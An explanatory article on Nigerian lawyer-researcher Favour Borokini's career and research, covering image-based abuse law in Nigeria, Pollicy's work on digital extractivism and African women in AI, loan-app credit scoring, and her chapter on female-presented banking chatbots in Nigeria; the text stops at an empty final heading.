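# Favour Borokini's career and research: Nigeria, Pollicy and the University of Nottingham

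## Legal training in Nigeria and the move into technology policy

Favour Borokini is a Nigerian lawyer and researcher who studies how digital technology, particularly artificial intelligence (AI), affects African women. After a law degree, she went into technology policy and then worked on AI at Pollicy, a feminist data and technology organisation in Uganda. In 2022 she began a PhD at the University of Nottingham, in England, on the ethics of avatars, the digital images that represent people online.

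Borokini has a law degree from the University of Benin, in Nigeria, according to *Favour Borokini Presents at Feminist Jurisprudence Annual Workshop, University of Oxford* (2025), published by Horizon CDT, the doctoral training centre at Nottingham that supports her PhD. In *Coming to the End of a Norm*, an essay about her doctoral work, she calls herself a feminist Nigerian lawyer and criticises the use of customary law in Nigeria to deny women rights that the constitution recognises. A similar gap between rights on paper and rights people can use exists in the area of law that first drew her towards technology.

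### The turn to technology in 2020

Borokini described her change of direction in an interview for Women in AI Ethics' *#IamthefutureofAI Series*, a campaign that began in March 2022 to publicise the careers of women and non-binary people in the field. She had liked science fiction since childhood and saw technology as a good thing, associating it with the growth of Western countries. She was also a women's rights advocate and expected to become a campaigner in the non-profit sector. For a long time, her interests in technology and women's rights had little to do with each other.

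In 2020 Borokini saw what she called revenge pornography spread on Twitter in Nigeria. Some of the comments shocked and confused her, so she started reading and came across Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University in England who works on pornography, sexual violence and online abuse. From that research, Borokini concluded that people were repeating offline forms of abuse online, on a scale she had not suspected.

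McGlynn studies image-based abuse, which means making or sharing intimate images of someone without that person's consent, including fakes made with AI. Now and Men, a podcast that interviewed her, defines it similarly, as taking, creating or sharing such images. The term is wider than the older "revenge pornography", which suggests a vindictive former partner and so leaves out the stranger who steals pictures from a phone, the blackmailer, and the person who shares an image for amusement. The older term also labels as pornography a picture that the woman in it may never have meant anyone else to see.

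Borokini next read about deepfake pornography, which led her from online abuse to AI. The face-swapping programs of the time used machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns patterns from examples. A typical one trained on many pictures of two people. One part of the program learned to compress any face into a short numerical description of its expression, angle and lighting, and two other parts each learned to rebuild one of the two faces from such a description. The user then gave the program a video of the first person, and it rebuilt every frame with the second person's face. Ordinary social media photographs could be enough, so a woman could become a target without ever having taken an intimate picture. Borokini said she became very interested in AI as a whole once she understood that these videos relied on machine learning.

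In *Equality Culture Club* (2026), an Equality Now interview about her book *Exposed*, McGlynn discussed AI-driven harms and the normalisation of image-based abuse, and argued that recent changes to British law could be a turning point.

### Image-based abuse in Nigerian law

In 2020, Nigerian law dealt with the problem mostly through obscenity and harassment offences. The closest federal offence was in section 24 of the Cybercrimes Act 2015, which made it a crime to knowingly or intentionally send a grossly offensive, pornographic, indecent, obscene or menacing message by computer. The maximum penalty was three years in prison, a fine of seven million naira, or both. Other parts of the section covered threats and harassment, including threats to a person's reputation to extort money, and could apply to someone who demanded payment for keeping pictures private. The Violence Against Persons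 (Prohibition) Act 2015 made emotional, verbal and psychological abuse an offence, but it applied directly only in the Federal Capital Territory around Abuja. Elsewhere, a victim depended on whether her state had passed its own law.

A prosecutor could use section 24 against a man who posted a former girlfriend's pictures, but the offence depended on the character of the message, not on consent. Read literally, it also covered a woman who sent an intimate picture to her partner, since she had sent a pornographic message by computer. The offence required sending a message, so the section did not clearly cover making a deepfake and keeping it.

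Parliament amended section 24 in 2024, after years of complaints that the authorities used it against journalists and critics and after the court of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, had ruled against it. The amendment, which was meant to protect speech, removed the broad terms, such as "grossly offensive", but kept the ban on pornographic messages, along with a narrower offence of sending messages known to be false. It changed little for victims of image-based abuse, because the offence still depends on whether a posted image is pornographic, regardless of consent. In England and Wales, by contrast, the basic offence since January 2024 has been sharing an intimate image without consent, and the prosecution need not prove that the sender wanted to cause distress.

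### First posts, and a shortage of critical research

Borokini said her AI career began with an internship at Lighthouse3, the consulting firm of Mia Dand, who also founded Women in AI Ethics. The programme placed her in a small group of trainees mentored by Maria Axente, then a responsible AI specialist at the accountancy firm PwC in Britain. The group discussed the ethical problems of AI, and much of the evidence came from countries where companies and governments already used the technology widely. The extent of the harm there stunned Borokini, and she began to ask what the same systems could do in Nigeria and elsewhere in Africa, and to the women around her.

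When she looked for African work on that question, she found little. In the 2022 interview she said that a lot of effort went into deploying AI in Africa and presenting it as a route to industrial revolution, while too few people examined what might go wrong. She gave no figures, and some researchers were studying such risks. Oarabile Mudongo, a policy researcher at Research ICT Africa, was writing a master's thesis on automated facial recognition and algorithm-assisted decisions at about the time of the interview. But her impression fits a later study of AI policy across the continent, Yilma and Wodajo's *Strategy as Governance*, which found that recent national and continental documents still placed considerable emphasis on the opportunities of AI. Because policy documents are not research, and governments have their own reasons to be optimistic, this finding supports her description of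 the general mood better than her claim about scholarship.

Borokini also saw an advantage in African countries having adopted less AI than richer ones, because they could study the damage elsewhere and look for their own weak points before adopting more. She wanted lawyers, activists, health workers, community workers and ordinary people in markets and on the street involved, because developers who spoke to none of them would not find out what the risks were. Her argument is strongest for systems that a government has yet to buy, and weaker for those already in use, such as the loan apps and border controls she mentioned in the same interview.

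Her first role was as a research assistant at Tech Hive Advisory, a Nigerian technology consultancy. She tracked technology policy and regulation across West Africa, and worked on projects about telemedicine, data governance and data regulation. She remembered the work as gruelling. She did not stay long, but the job gave her experience quickly when, by her own account, she had many interests but little practice. AI was not the firm's main business then, though her managers, including Ridwan Oloyede, encouraged her interest in it.

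Two further roles involved AI more directly. She worked as a content writer for Ethical Intelligence, a British consultancy that advises founders and chief executives on whom a product will affect and how to reduce its biases and harms. It describes its clients as leadership, product design and technical teams, so this work approached ethics from the company's point of view. She also became an affiliate of The Future Society, a research and advisory organisation, where she joined a group whose work included projects on AI in relation to modern slavery and human trafficking, and helping African countries write national AI strategies.

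### A law graduate among engineers

Borokini's law degree was an obstacle throughout this period. Asked about barriers in Women in AI Ethics' *AI Ethics Profiles & Career Journeys* (2024), a collection of written interviews, she replied that she could not apply for many AI research jobs because her background was in law. In 2022 she had said she thought a degree in computer science, engineering or perhaps statistics would at least have helped her enter the field, and that without one she could not make contributions she felt capable of making. She added that the field tended to disregard the lived experience of people in contemporary Africa, apart from a few stereotypes.

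This led her to a wider criticism of the short courses in ethics or bias that technology companies and training providers had begun to offer engineers. She mentioned three-week boot camps, and thought no such course could make up for four or five years of university study in the social sciences or humanities. Three weeks is very little time to learn how discrimination works or how a society's history shapes its institutions. If a company believes that a short course has taught its engineers ethics, it also has less reason to employ someone who spent years on the subject.

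A defender of the courses can reply that nobody designed them to replace a degree. Engineers choose the training data, decide what a system should optimise and settle many small questions that never reach an ethics specialist. If they cannot recognise a problem, the specialist will not hear about it. Three weeks can therefore be enough if the aim is only to teach engineers to notice when something is wrong and ask for help. The defender can also argue that if brief training can never make up for a full degree, a lawyer who has learned machine learning on the job is poorly placed to judge technical systems. This objection is more awkward for Borokini. Yet people do move between the fields successfully. Irene Solaiman, policy director at the AI company Hugging Face, told Women in AI Ethics that she came from human rights policy and learned to code in graduate school.

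Anna Danes, an AI ethics consultant with degrees in communications and humanities, complicates both positions in the same collection. She found that technical teams often felt responsible for the fairness of their work but lacked the right tools and a way to escalate concerns within the company. If she is right, more awareness will not help much where it already exists, and a longer course would fail for the same reason as a short one. A graduate in sociology or law would not solve the problem either, unless they had the authority to act on what the engineers told them.

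Borokini's criticism is therefore strongest against companies that use a course as a reason not to hire. It does not show that the courses are useless, and she did not compare products built with and without such training. A law degree also did not rule out every role in the field. Aurélie Jacquet, a lawyer in the same collection, leads work on international AI standards for Australia and considers being the lawyer in the room her strength. The barrier Borokini describes seems to have been higher in research jobs than in policy and governance.

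### Pollicy and afrofeminism

Borokini had worked in technology policy for close to a year when she came across research on online violence by Pollicy, a feminist organisation in Uganda that studies data and technology, including their effects on women. She had previously seen reports of this kind only from the United Nations and large international charities. She wrote to Pollicy's founder, Neema Iyer, offering to help, and joined a couple of months later.

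She worked remotely from Nigeria as a data and digital rights researcher, and her subjects included technology-facilitated violence against women. AfriSIG, the African School on Internet Governance, lists her under Pollicy among its 2021 fellows, so she had joined Pollicy by October of that year. The Association for Progressive Communications runs the school each year with the African Union Commission and Research ICT Africa. It normally lasts five days, but the pandemic moved the 2021 edition online, where it ran over two weeks. The curriculum included internet infrastructure, data protection, cybersecurity, content regulation and gender, and the fellows took part in a simulated negotiation that had to end in an agreed statement or policy brief. The sessions on standards and protocols covered some of the technical background that a lawyer without a technical degree would lack.

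The following spring she joined a research group at the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American organisation that studies national AI policies. CAIDP's *Research Group 2022 (spring)* lists lawyers, data scientists, a technology manager from UNICEF and a doctoral student in cancer research among the group's members.

Pollicy's feminist approach to AI research attracted Borokini. She later called her own approach afrofeminism, meaning feminism that builds its theories from the varied realities and histories of African and Black women. In *Afrofeminist Ethics Concerns in the Design and Use of Avatars*, she takes the definition from the Ugandan legal scholar Sylvia Tamale, for whom this feminism "distinctly seeks to create its own theories and discourses". Borokini had found the concept of image-based abuse in British legal scholarship. Before applying such a concept to Nigeria,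 an afrofeminist must first ask how African women themselves experience the harm, and which laws, customs and institutions they can turn to. Borokini asked similar questions about AI in Pollicy's African Women in AI project.

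## Research at Pollicy on digital extractivism and African women in AI

Borokini's work on AI at Pollicy was part of broader research into who profits when Africans use digital technology. *Automated Imperialism, Expansionist Dreams* (2021) argues that foreign companies take much of the value, in ways that repeat colonial trade. Borokini was the paper's third author, with Neema Iyer, Garnett Achieng and Uri Ludger.

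### Digital extractivism

Digital extractivism means using digital technology to take data, labour, money or resources from a region while returning little to it. Iyer and colleagues compared it with colonial rule, starting with infrastructure. Colonial governments built railways and ports to carry raw materials to Europe, and had little interest in linking African communities to one another. The researchers saw a similar purpose in Free Basics, a Facebook app that gave access to selected websites without data charges and was live in 28 African countries by July 2019. Users got free news and health information, while Facebook kept the data on its own servers and could learn what people did outside its site.

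The four authors identified nine methods of extraction and illustrated each with a case.

| Method | What the authors object to | Main case |
|---|---|---|
| Digital labour | Companies hire where wages are low and labour law is weak | Outsourcing in South Africa |
| Illicit financial flows | Multinationals pay little or no tax where they earn revenue | Uber's Dutch shell companies |
| Data extraction | Companies profit from user data where privacy law is weak | Free Basics |
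| Natural resource mining | Countries export minerals and import the finished devices | Coltan in the Democratic Republic of Congo |
| Infrastructure monopolies | Foreign firms build and control the networks | Chinese-built telecoms networks |
| Digital lending | Lenders combine high charges, data collection and shaming | Opera's loan apps in Kenya |
| Funding structures | Investors favour foreign founders over African ones | Jumia, an online retailer incorporated in Berlin |
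| Beta testing | Organisations try out systems on people who cannot refuse | Biometric registration of refugees |
| Platform governance | Foreign companies moderate speech with little local knowledge | Facebook during the Ethiopian unrest of 2020 |

Digital labour includes freelance work through sites such as Upwork and jobs at outsourcing firms that label data or moderate content. In 2020 South Africa overtook India as the preferred place for British companies to send call-centre and office work, where they could pay 40 to 50% less than at home. Researchers have found close monitoring, stress, insecure contracts and no collective bargaining. Facebook paid content moderators in the United States at least $1,000 each in compensation for mental health problems, but offered nothing to moderators elsewhere who saw similar material.

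The authors acknowledge that these workers often earned more than people in traditional local jobs. Whether the work is extraction depends on what the pay is compared with, and the authors compare a wage of $9 a day with the billions that companies can earn from the products. They propose that countries demand permanent contracts and higher pay, but recognise that a country that does so may lose the work to a cheaper one. They therefore recommend that unions coordinate across countries and continents.

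To get a digital loan, a borrower installs an app and gives it access to her phone. The app may collect her contacts, call records, location and text messages, which the lender uses to predict whether she will repay. She gets the money almost at once, without collateral, but if she pays late, the lender may contact her friends and relatives to shame her.

Opera, a Norwegian company, ran several such loan apps in Kenya and, for a time, Nigeria, charging between 365 and 876% a year, or 1 to 2.4% a day. At those rates, simple interest on a two-week loan of 1,000 Kenyan shillings would be between 140 and 336 shillings. Some borrowers took a loan from one app to repay another. Lenders in Kenya also lent to people without checking whether they could repay, because they needed examples of default as well as repayment for their scoring models. Borrowers who defaulted still owed the money, although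 their data had helped to improve the lender's model.

The interest rates come from Hindenburg Research, an investment firm that profited when the shares of companies it criticised fell. Opera rejected the firm's report. A regulator's check of actual loan contracts would be better evidence, though Hindenburg's financial stake does not make its figures wrong.

The wider report is based on interviews with experts and a desk review of academic papers, essays and blog posts. This method can show that a practice exists and that companies in different industries behave similarly, but not how common the practice is or whether a country loses more than it gains. The report's cases are illustrations, and some are weaker than others. It presents SafeBoda, a Ugandan motorcycle-taxi app, as an example of data leaving Africa because the app shared user data with an American analytics company, but adds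 that the Ugandan regulator cleared SafeBoda of wrongdoing.

The concept is also very broad. Poor moderation of Amharic posts can do serious harm, but it is hard to say what the company has extracted by neglecting moderation. A tax authority, a labour inspector and a privacy regulator would each need a different remedy, and the label does not help them choose one. It is more useful for showing that the same country can have weak bargaining power in all these areas at once. Several of the recommendations address that weakness, including joint action through the African free trade area and a broader version of the Malabo Convention, the African Union's treaty on cybersecurity and data protection. Only eight states had ratified the treaty when the paper was written, but it came into force in 2023, after the fifteenth ratification.

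### The African Women in AI project

Pollicy's African Women in AI project studied women both as people affected by AI and as people who build it. According to Pollicy's *African Women in AI*, Sandra Nabulega led the research when it began in 2021, while Borokini writes on her website that she led the project. Nabulega co-wrote the first paper with Borokini and Achieng but neither of the later two, so Borokini probably took over after the first. Iyer writes in *A growing list of brilliant women shaping AI in Africa* that she supervised all the papers.

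That first paper, Pollicy's *Engendering AI* (2021), is a 22-page overview. Its three authors asked which AI applications already existed in Africa, what helped or hindered their development, and what ethical problems they raised for women. Most of the paper describes the industry and its obstacles, and the section on gender is about two pages long. It provided background for the later papers more than it tested any claim about discrimination.

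Iyer explained the purpose of the research in a 2022 interview on The Good Robot podcast, *Neema Iyer on Afrofeminist Approaches to AI Governance and Policy*. Like Borokini, she saw Africa's limited use of AI as a chance to act early. She proposed yearly gender audits of each system's good and bad effects on women and marginalised groups. She also said that many women have no internet access and that researchers have hardly any data on them. An auditor who relied on existing data would therefore know least about these women.

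### Women as users of AI

In February 2022, Borokini published a second paper, *Encoded Biases & Future Imaginaries*, with Bonnita Nyamwire, Achieng and Iyer. It draws on existing literature and short case studies to examine how AI could benefit African women as users and how it could harm them.

They found benefits as well as threats. Masakhane, a network of African researchers, builds translation tools for African languages, which could also help platforms recognise abuse that women receive in those languages. CHIL AI, a Ugandan company, offers medical consultations and referrals through a chatbot. The threats included surveillance, job losses, mistaken content moderation and chatbots presented as female, a subject Borokini later returned to.

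Their discussion of facial recognition raises a dilemma about training these systems on more African faces. Doing so could reduce errors, which earlier research had found were most common with dark-skinned women, but a more accurate system also helps an abusive police force find the people it wants. In Kenya, where the authors describe the state treating Somali and Muslim women as security risks, a woman might be worse off if the camera recognised her correctly. Only law and politics can limit what the police do with a correct match.

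Some of the evidence does not concern African women in particular. From 2015, for example, Britain's Home Office used an algorithm to sort visa applications by risk into green, amber and red, and later announced that it would stop. A parliamentary inquiry found that the visa system as a whole discriminated heavily against Africans. Borokini and colleagues inferred that similar tools could keep African women from travelling without the women knowing why. This is plausible, but the inquiry's finding does not show that women fared worse than men.

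Under the recommendations, universities should train more women in technical subjects and teach those subjects alongside the arts and social sciences. Governments should consult the public before buying AI systems and give people a way to seek redress. Companies should design for women's safety from the start, for instance by letting a woman mute someone when blocking him could put her in danger.

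### Loan apps as a worked case

The second paper describes how lending algorithms may discriminate against women. Women are less likely than men to have bank accounts, so banks know little about them. Loan apps offer credit without a bank record, but in return they collect intrusive personal data and use it to score the borrower. If the score is biased or nobody can explain it, a tool meant to include women may exclude them.

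Borokini and colleagues put the banking gap between men and women in sub-Saharan Africa at 37%, but they appear to have taken the women's share for the gap. The World Bank's Global Findex survey of 2017 found that 37% of women and 48% of men there had an account with a bank or a mobile money service, a gap of 11 percentage points. The 2025 edition of the survey found that 40% of adults in the region had a mobile money account, up from 27% three years earlier. Many people without a bank account therefore have some record of payments that a lender could use.

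It is less clear that women without bank accounts turn to loan apps. The paper also cites gender gaps of 13% in mobile phone ownership and 37% in mobile internet use, and a woman without a smartphone cannot install a loan app. The same disadvantage may lead some women to expensive digital loans and leave others with no formal credit. The discussion of lending has no figures on how many borrowers were women.

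There is better evidence that the apps collected intrusive data. Besides contacts, some lenders counted the selfies on a customer's phone, the games installed and the videos made each month. A 2021 report on Nigerian lenders, also cited in the paper, found that 32% used machine learning or other AI to score customers, and that only one of these disclosed it in its privacy notice. The argument about biased algorithms therefore applied to about a third of the lenders examined.

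It is unclear whether the scores treated women unfairly. A model trained on past loans can learn from a period when lenders gave women fewer or smaller ones. CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, made a similar point about biased historical data in *Navigating the Intersection of AI, Data Protection, and Gender in Africa*. Testing for unfair treatment would require comparing the scores and loan terms of men and women who were equally likely to repay. An app could also help women with no credit history, who may do better with a score based on their phones than with a bank that refuses them outright. Harm can also arise before any scoring. A Research ICT Africa paper described in IDRC's *Meet the AI4D Africa partners leading policy research* found that male dominance of African financial technology limited the development of products meant for women.

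Since the paper appeared, regulators have dealt mainly with licensing, privacy and harassment. Kenya's central bank began licensing digital lenders in 2022, under rules that forbid them to use borrowers' contact lists to pressure them over late payments. In 2023 Google barred personal loan apps in its Play store from reading users' contacts and photos. Nigeria's consumer protection commission introduced an interim registration scheme in 2022 and fuller regulations in July 2025, with fines of up to 100 million naira or 1% of turnover. These measures address the shaming and some of the data collection that the Pollicy researchers described, but a licensed lender that doesn't use contact lists could still use a credit score that works badly for women.

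### Women who work in AI

Borokini wrote the third paper, *Pivots, Perseverances & Pleasures* (2022), with Nyamwire, Iyer and Meital Kupfer. They interviewed women who build or use AI in their work to learn how African women enter the field, what holds them back and what would help. They cite a 2021 survey of 160 companies in 21 African countries, which found that women made up 29% of the AI workforce.

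The team held in-depth interviews with eleven women from Nigeria, Ghana, Cameroon, Tunisia, Rwanda, Kenya, Tanzania and Mauritius. The women worked in fields including health, agriculture, finance, energy, education and language technology. The researchers found them through peer networks and referrals, transcribed the recordings and grouped passages into themes. They had hoped to reach 28 women through interviews and two focus groups, but too few were available, and they found nobody from Southern Africa.

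Several participants had entered the field by chance. A Tanzanian lecturer discovered data science at a summer school in Uganda in 2016 and taught herself the subject while she continued to teach. Eight of the eleven had learned AI through a mix of courses, internships, workshops and boot camps, partly because many universities had no suitable degree. This is in some tension with Borokini's criticism of ethics boot camps, although an engineer who misunderstands discrimination may not discover the mistake as a programmer can by testing her code.

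The women described prejudice and practical obstacles. The Tanzanian lecturer said people assumed a developer had written her code, and that examiners treated her students more harshly because their supervisor was a woman. A Nigerian participant had cooked during work meetings because her family still expected her to do the housework. In Mauritius, employers gave single women extra work during the pandemic, assuming they had more time. Others, like their male colleagues, struggled with visas, unreliable electricity and a lack of data.

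They also spoke about what they enjoyed, which explains the last word of the title. Through AI, they had gained research grants, doctoral places, friends in other countries and, for some, more free time. A participant from Ghana was helping to build a translation app for Ghanaian languages that large companies had neglected.

Drawing on these experiences, the participants recommended refresher training after maternity leave, AI in school and university curricula, internships, grants for women, and machine-readable public data. A Rwandan participant argued that coding programmes for girls would fail if fathers and husbands continued to hold women back, so men needed education too. Borokini and colleagues added that companies could use hiring quotas and put women on hiring committees.

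Eleven interviews can reveal obstacles that a workforce survey would miss, but they cannot show how common those obstacles are. The sample also includes only women who stayed in the field. Those who left might have described worse discrimination, or reasons for leaving that no participant mentioned. The paper explains its sample size inconsistently. It attributes the number to saturation, the point at which further interviews stop producing new themes, but elsewhere says that the researchers could not reach their planned sample of 28 women.

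Their conclusion goes further than the interviews support. They assert a direct connection between the small number of women in AI and algorithms biased against women. Participants believed that women notice problems men overlook, which may well be true, but testing it would require comparing products made by different teams.

### Afrofeminist principles for data

Borokini's last contribution to this line of work at Pollicy was to *Principles of Afro-feminist AI Data*, a set of principles for policymakers that she conceived with Bobina Zulfa. Zulfa wrote it with Amber Sinha, and Iyer reviewed it. It was published in 2023, after Borokini had left for Nottingham. A speaker in *Afro feminist AI governance challenges and lessons* (2022), a session at the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum, said that many AI frameworks already existed but left gaps concerning African women.

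*Principles of Afro-feminist AI Data*, by Sinha and Zulfa, starts from consent. It borrows from feminist writing on sexual violence the idea that agreement means little unless both people are free and equal. By this standard, a woman who needs a loan today does not meaningfully consent when an app will lend only if she gives it access to her phone, because she cannot negotiate. A critic could object that almost every consumer contract would fail the same test, and that the woman may still prefer the loan to nothing. Regulators can avoid part of this problem by banning the abusive condition and leaving the loan available, as Kenya did with the use of contact lists.

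The document also proposes that governments assess an AI system's effects before introducing it and at intervals afterwards. It recommends that officials start by talking to the people affected and defining harm with them, instead of designing for a universal user and adding women's needs later. For identity systems, Sinha and Zulfa suggest asking for less information when less is at stake. For example, a person could prove only her age range for a low-risk service and give fuller details where the risk is higher.

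Borrowers should also be able to find out how a lender reached their score and appeal against it. Nigeria's 2023 Data Protection Act moves in this direction. It restricts important decisions made entirely by machine and, where it allows them, generally lets people ask for human intervention and contest the result. Borrowers can use that right only if they know a machine made the decision, which is why the missing privacy notices matter.

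Other proposals are harder to turn into rules. One is for communities to govern data collectively, through arrangements such as data trusts, in which trustees manage data on behalf of the people it describes. This proposal draws on African communitarian ethics, which values a person's duties to others as well as her rights. Collective control could give people more bargaining power with large companies than any individual has. But someone has to speak for the community, and Borokini herself criticizes customary law in Nigeria for denying women rights that the constitution grants them. If male elders or officials ran a data trust, a woman could lose control of her medical or financial records to people much closer to her than a foreign company. Sinha and Zulfa also hold that privacy belongs to the person wherever she goes, online or in public, and a data trust would need to let her enforce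 that right against her own community.

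## The argument against female chatbots in Nigerian banks

The African Women in AI papers had listed chatbots presented as female among the threats, and Borokini returned to the subject in *The Use of Gendered Chatbots in Nigeria*, the sixth chapter of the open-access book *Responsible AI in Africa* (2023). Her co-authors, Kutoma Wakunuma and Simisola Akintoye of De Montfort University in Leicester, edited the book with their colleague Damian Eke. Akintoye lectures in law and was the data protection officer of the Human Brain Project, a large European research programme. Borokini had started her PhD by the time the book came out. In Horizon CDT's *CDT student publishes chapter in Responsible AI in Africa*, she thanked the editors for the chance to write about technology and gender equality.

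A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation with a user in text or speech. It is "gendered" when its design leads people to think of it as a man or a woman. A name, cartoon face, voice, pronoun or manner of speaking can do this. Most of the Nigerian banks' bots exchanged text messages in apps such as WhatsApp, so their names and pictures mattered more than their voices.

### Counting the bots

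Borokini, Wakunuma and Akintoye looked for chatbots at the 22 commercial banks listed by the Central Bank of Nigeria, searching the banks' websites and social media, news reports and blogs. They classified each bot by its name, its picture and other descriptions, such as "she". By December 2021 they had found bots at ten banks, two of which had discontinued theirs.

They concluded that 70% of the bots were female, but the chapter is inconsistent about which ones. Its table lists Ecobank's Rafiki, whose name is Swahili for "friend", as gender-neutral, while the text includes Rafiki's picture among those with women's make-up, hair and clothes. If Rafiki is counted as female, seven of the ten bots were female, one was male and two were neither; otherwise, six were female. The classification also relies heavily on pictures, since the authors considered only three of the names, Kiki, Ivy and Tamada,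 to be female.

An earlier survey found a lower share of female bots. Abdulquadri, Mogaji and colleagues (2021), in *Digital transformation in financial services provision*, contacted the same number of banks in 2020 and tried every bot they found. Thirteen banks had 16 bots between them, of which six were female and one was male. Female bots made up only 38% of the total, partly because the team included nameless services, some with people typing the answers. When the researchers wrote to Unity Bank, they got a reply seven minutes later, in Nigerian Pidgin, assuring them that a human was there. In both surveys, Nigerian banks that gave a chatbot a gender nearly always chose female.

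First City Monument Bank's chatbot, Temi, greeted customers by name and introduced itself as "your banker". The bank's publicity called Temi a "personal person" who would always have time for the customer and would never reply with a curt "k". Sterling Bank promoted Kiki as a bot that would never "air" a message, slang for ignoring it.

The exception was Leo, which United Bank for Africa (UBA) launched in 2018 as the first chatbot from a Nigerian commercial bank. Leo's picture shows a young man with short hair and a sharp jaw, usually in a T-shirt and jeans, sometimes in a suit or a Yoruba cap. Akeem Salam told Techpoint Africa that the bank wanted a short, memorable name, and that Leo also suited the strength and agility of the lion, UBA's symbol.

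### The steps of the argument

The chapter moves from what the bots look like to what they do to women. The evidence becomes less Nigerian along the way.

| Premise | Evidence from Nigeria | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Banks usually present chatbots as female | The survey of 22 banks | A study of 1,375 chatbots, which found the same tendency, especially in customer service |
| The designs portray women as obliging and always available | Publicity for Temi and Kiki | A 2019 UNESCO report on voice assistants |
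| The choice reflects stereotypes held by mostly male designers | Figures on women in banking and software | UNESCO's report, and research on web designers in the United States |
| The designs shape how people see and treat women | A comparison with colonial rule | Research on how listeners judge women's voices |

An obvious objection to the claim about availability is that every chatbot is always available, including UBA's Leo. Banks introduced chatbots so that customers could get an answer even at midnight. The chapter does not systematically compare the publicity for male and female bots, which would be the best way to find out whether banks promised different things. Still, the publicity for Temi also includes a promise never to send a curt reply, which concerns manners rather than availability and invites customers to expect a particular kind of woman.

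The authors find the opposite pattern in Shehu, a chatbot that the charity Translators without Borders built to answer questions about COVID-19 in north-eastern Nigeria. The charity calls Shehu "it", but the name is a title for a learned person that men usually bear, and the chatbot's picture shows a man's traditional cap. The designers gave a male appearance to a source of authoritative knowledge. One health bot and one bank bot fit the authors' pattern, but they are too few to establish a rule about male chatbots.

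### Designers, customers and the choice of a woman

Borokini, Wakunuma and Akintoye explain the banks' choices by looking at employment. Women made up 18% of software developers in Nigeria, and men held 80% of the executive directorships at the central bank and the five biggest commercial banks. But women were well represented in service work. The three researchers see a direct relationship between these facts and the number of female bots, because men design the technology and picture a helpful employee as a woman.

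The figures are compatible with that explanation but do not establish it. The authors interviewed no designers or bank managers, and they acknowledge that the banks did not mention gender in their stated reasons for introducing chatbots. They also had no figures on women's share of jobs in Nigerian banks specifically. A team of women might have chosen a female bot too, particularly if its managers thought customers would like one.

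The usual commercial defence of female assistants is that customers prefer them, and some research supports this. The chapter itself cites research in which people found female bots more human and accepted them more readily. *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025) reviews studies in which female service robots left users more satisfied than male ones. Companies also have a commercial motive to give products a gender, because doing so is linked to greater attachment to them. Ashley Martin and Malia Mason found this link in a study of 9,767 Amazon reviews, according to PsyPost's *New psychology research finds people feel more attached to gendered technology* (2022).

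Borokini and her colleagues reply that a company that profits from a stereotype is still relying on it. This reply is persuasive, if limited. A bank could not justify refusing to hire women as loan officers by pointing out that its customers trusted men more. They compare the issue with the debate over robots made to look white, in which some scholars proposed blue or green skin and others answered that members of minorities benefit from seeing themselves represented. Borokini and her colleagues accept that female bots might have some similar value, but doubt that this is why banks create them.

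More recent evidence suggests that the defence may also be wrong about banks. Roozen, Raedts and colleagues (2025) showed 420 adults either a male or a female financial chatbot. Participants judged the male one more competent and were more willing to consult it. This removes much of the commercial case for a female bot in finance, but a bank that followed the finding would replace Temi with another male bot like Leo and so reinforce the belief that men are better with money.

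### Does the design harm women?

The authors fear that customers who get used to an obliging female bot will expect the same from women at the counter, and that employers will keep steering women into "soft" work and away from engineering. They also worry about a male bot that outperforms female ones. Newspapers had called Leo the smartest banking chatbot in Nigeria, which reminded the authors of the "glass escalator", the tendency for men in mostly female professions, such as nursing, to rise faster than their female colleagues.

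When researchers asked the bots for a cash machine, Fidelity Bank's female chatbot, Ivy, was the one that could ask for the customer's address and find the nearest, according to Mogaji (2021), in *More Nigerian banks are using chatbots to serve customers, with mixed results*. This was a single task, and Leo's reputation as the capable male chatbot may influence people whether or not it is deserved, but not all the female chatbots were incapable.

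The larger difficulty is that the chapter does not measure harm to women. It includes no survey of bank staff or of customers' views of female employees, and no comparison of branches before and after a chatbot was introduced. Much of its case comes from UNESCO's report, which concerned voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. It also cites a 1994 experiment in which listeners rated a presenter with a more stereotypically feminine voice as warmer but less intelligent and trustworthy. That experiment shows that people already hold stereotypes about women's voices, but not that using a chatbot strengthens them.

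Much of the newer research has the same limitation. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) had 402 people play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players do best together if both cooperate, but each can gain more by defecting while the other cooperates. The researchers labelled each partner as human or AI, and by gender. Participants also predicted what the partner would do, so the researchers could separate those who defected out of distrust from those who expected cooperation and took advantage of it.

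Participants cooperated in 59% of rounds with partners labelled female and 40% with those labelled male. Exploitation was the motive for 49% of defections against female partners and 18% of those against male partners. Across all rounds, participants exploited female partners about 20% of the time and male partners about 11%. The motive was most common against AI labelled female. Participants cooperated more with female partners but also exploited them more, which is broadly consistent with the chapter's argument.

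But the experiment shows people applying their existing attitudes to machines, whereas the chapter's argument depends on machines influencing people's attitudes. In *Humans bring gender bias to interactions with AI*, LMU Munich's account of the study, the researchers describe the reinforcement of existing biases as a risk. They did not test whether participants later treated women differently.

The closest evidence that female chatbots can shape beliefs about gender comes from research on image search. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) cites a study in which changing how Google image results represented men and women shifted people's beliefs about who does a job in reality. A banking app that always shows a woman as the helper could plausibly have a similar effect. The comparison is imperfect, though, because search results are presented as pictures of real workers, while Ivy is obviously a cartoon.

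Some evidence also counts against a simple link between female design and bad behaviour. *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023) reports an experiment in which men interrupted the assistants more often than women did, whatever the assistant's gender. Interrupting is much milder than abuse, but the finding suggests that changing an assistant's voice will not necessarily change how users treat it.

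How often Nigerians use the bots also matters. A 2024 KPMG survey, reported in TechCabal's *User insights, new priorities* (2025), found that 73% of retail banking customers in Nigeria rarely engaged with them. If hardly anyone talks to a bot, few people can learn from it how to treat women. One possible reply is that banks also put these characters in advertisements and on social media, where they reach people who have never opened the chat.

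The chapter's comparison with colonialism adds less to the argument. Colonial governments suppressed women's groups and chieftaincy titles in Nigeria, and colonial schools prepared girls for domestic work. The chapter suggests that chatbots could likewise impose new expectations on women. But a bank's chatbot has nothing comparable to a colonial government's power to abolish a woman's title by force. The comparison is more useful as a reminder that supposedly traditional gender roles in Nigeria have partly foreign origins.

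### What the authors ask for

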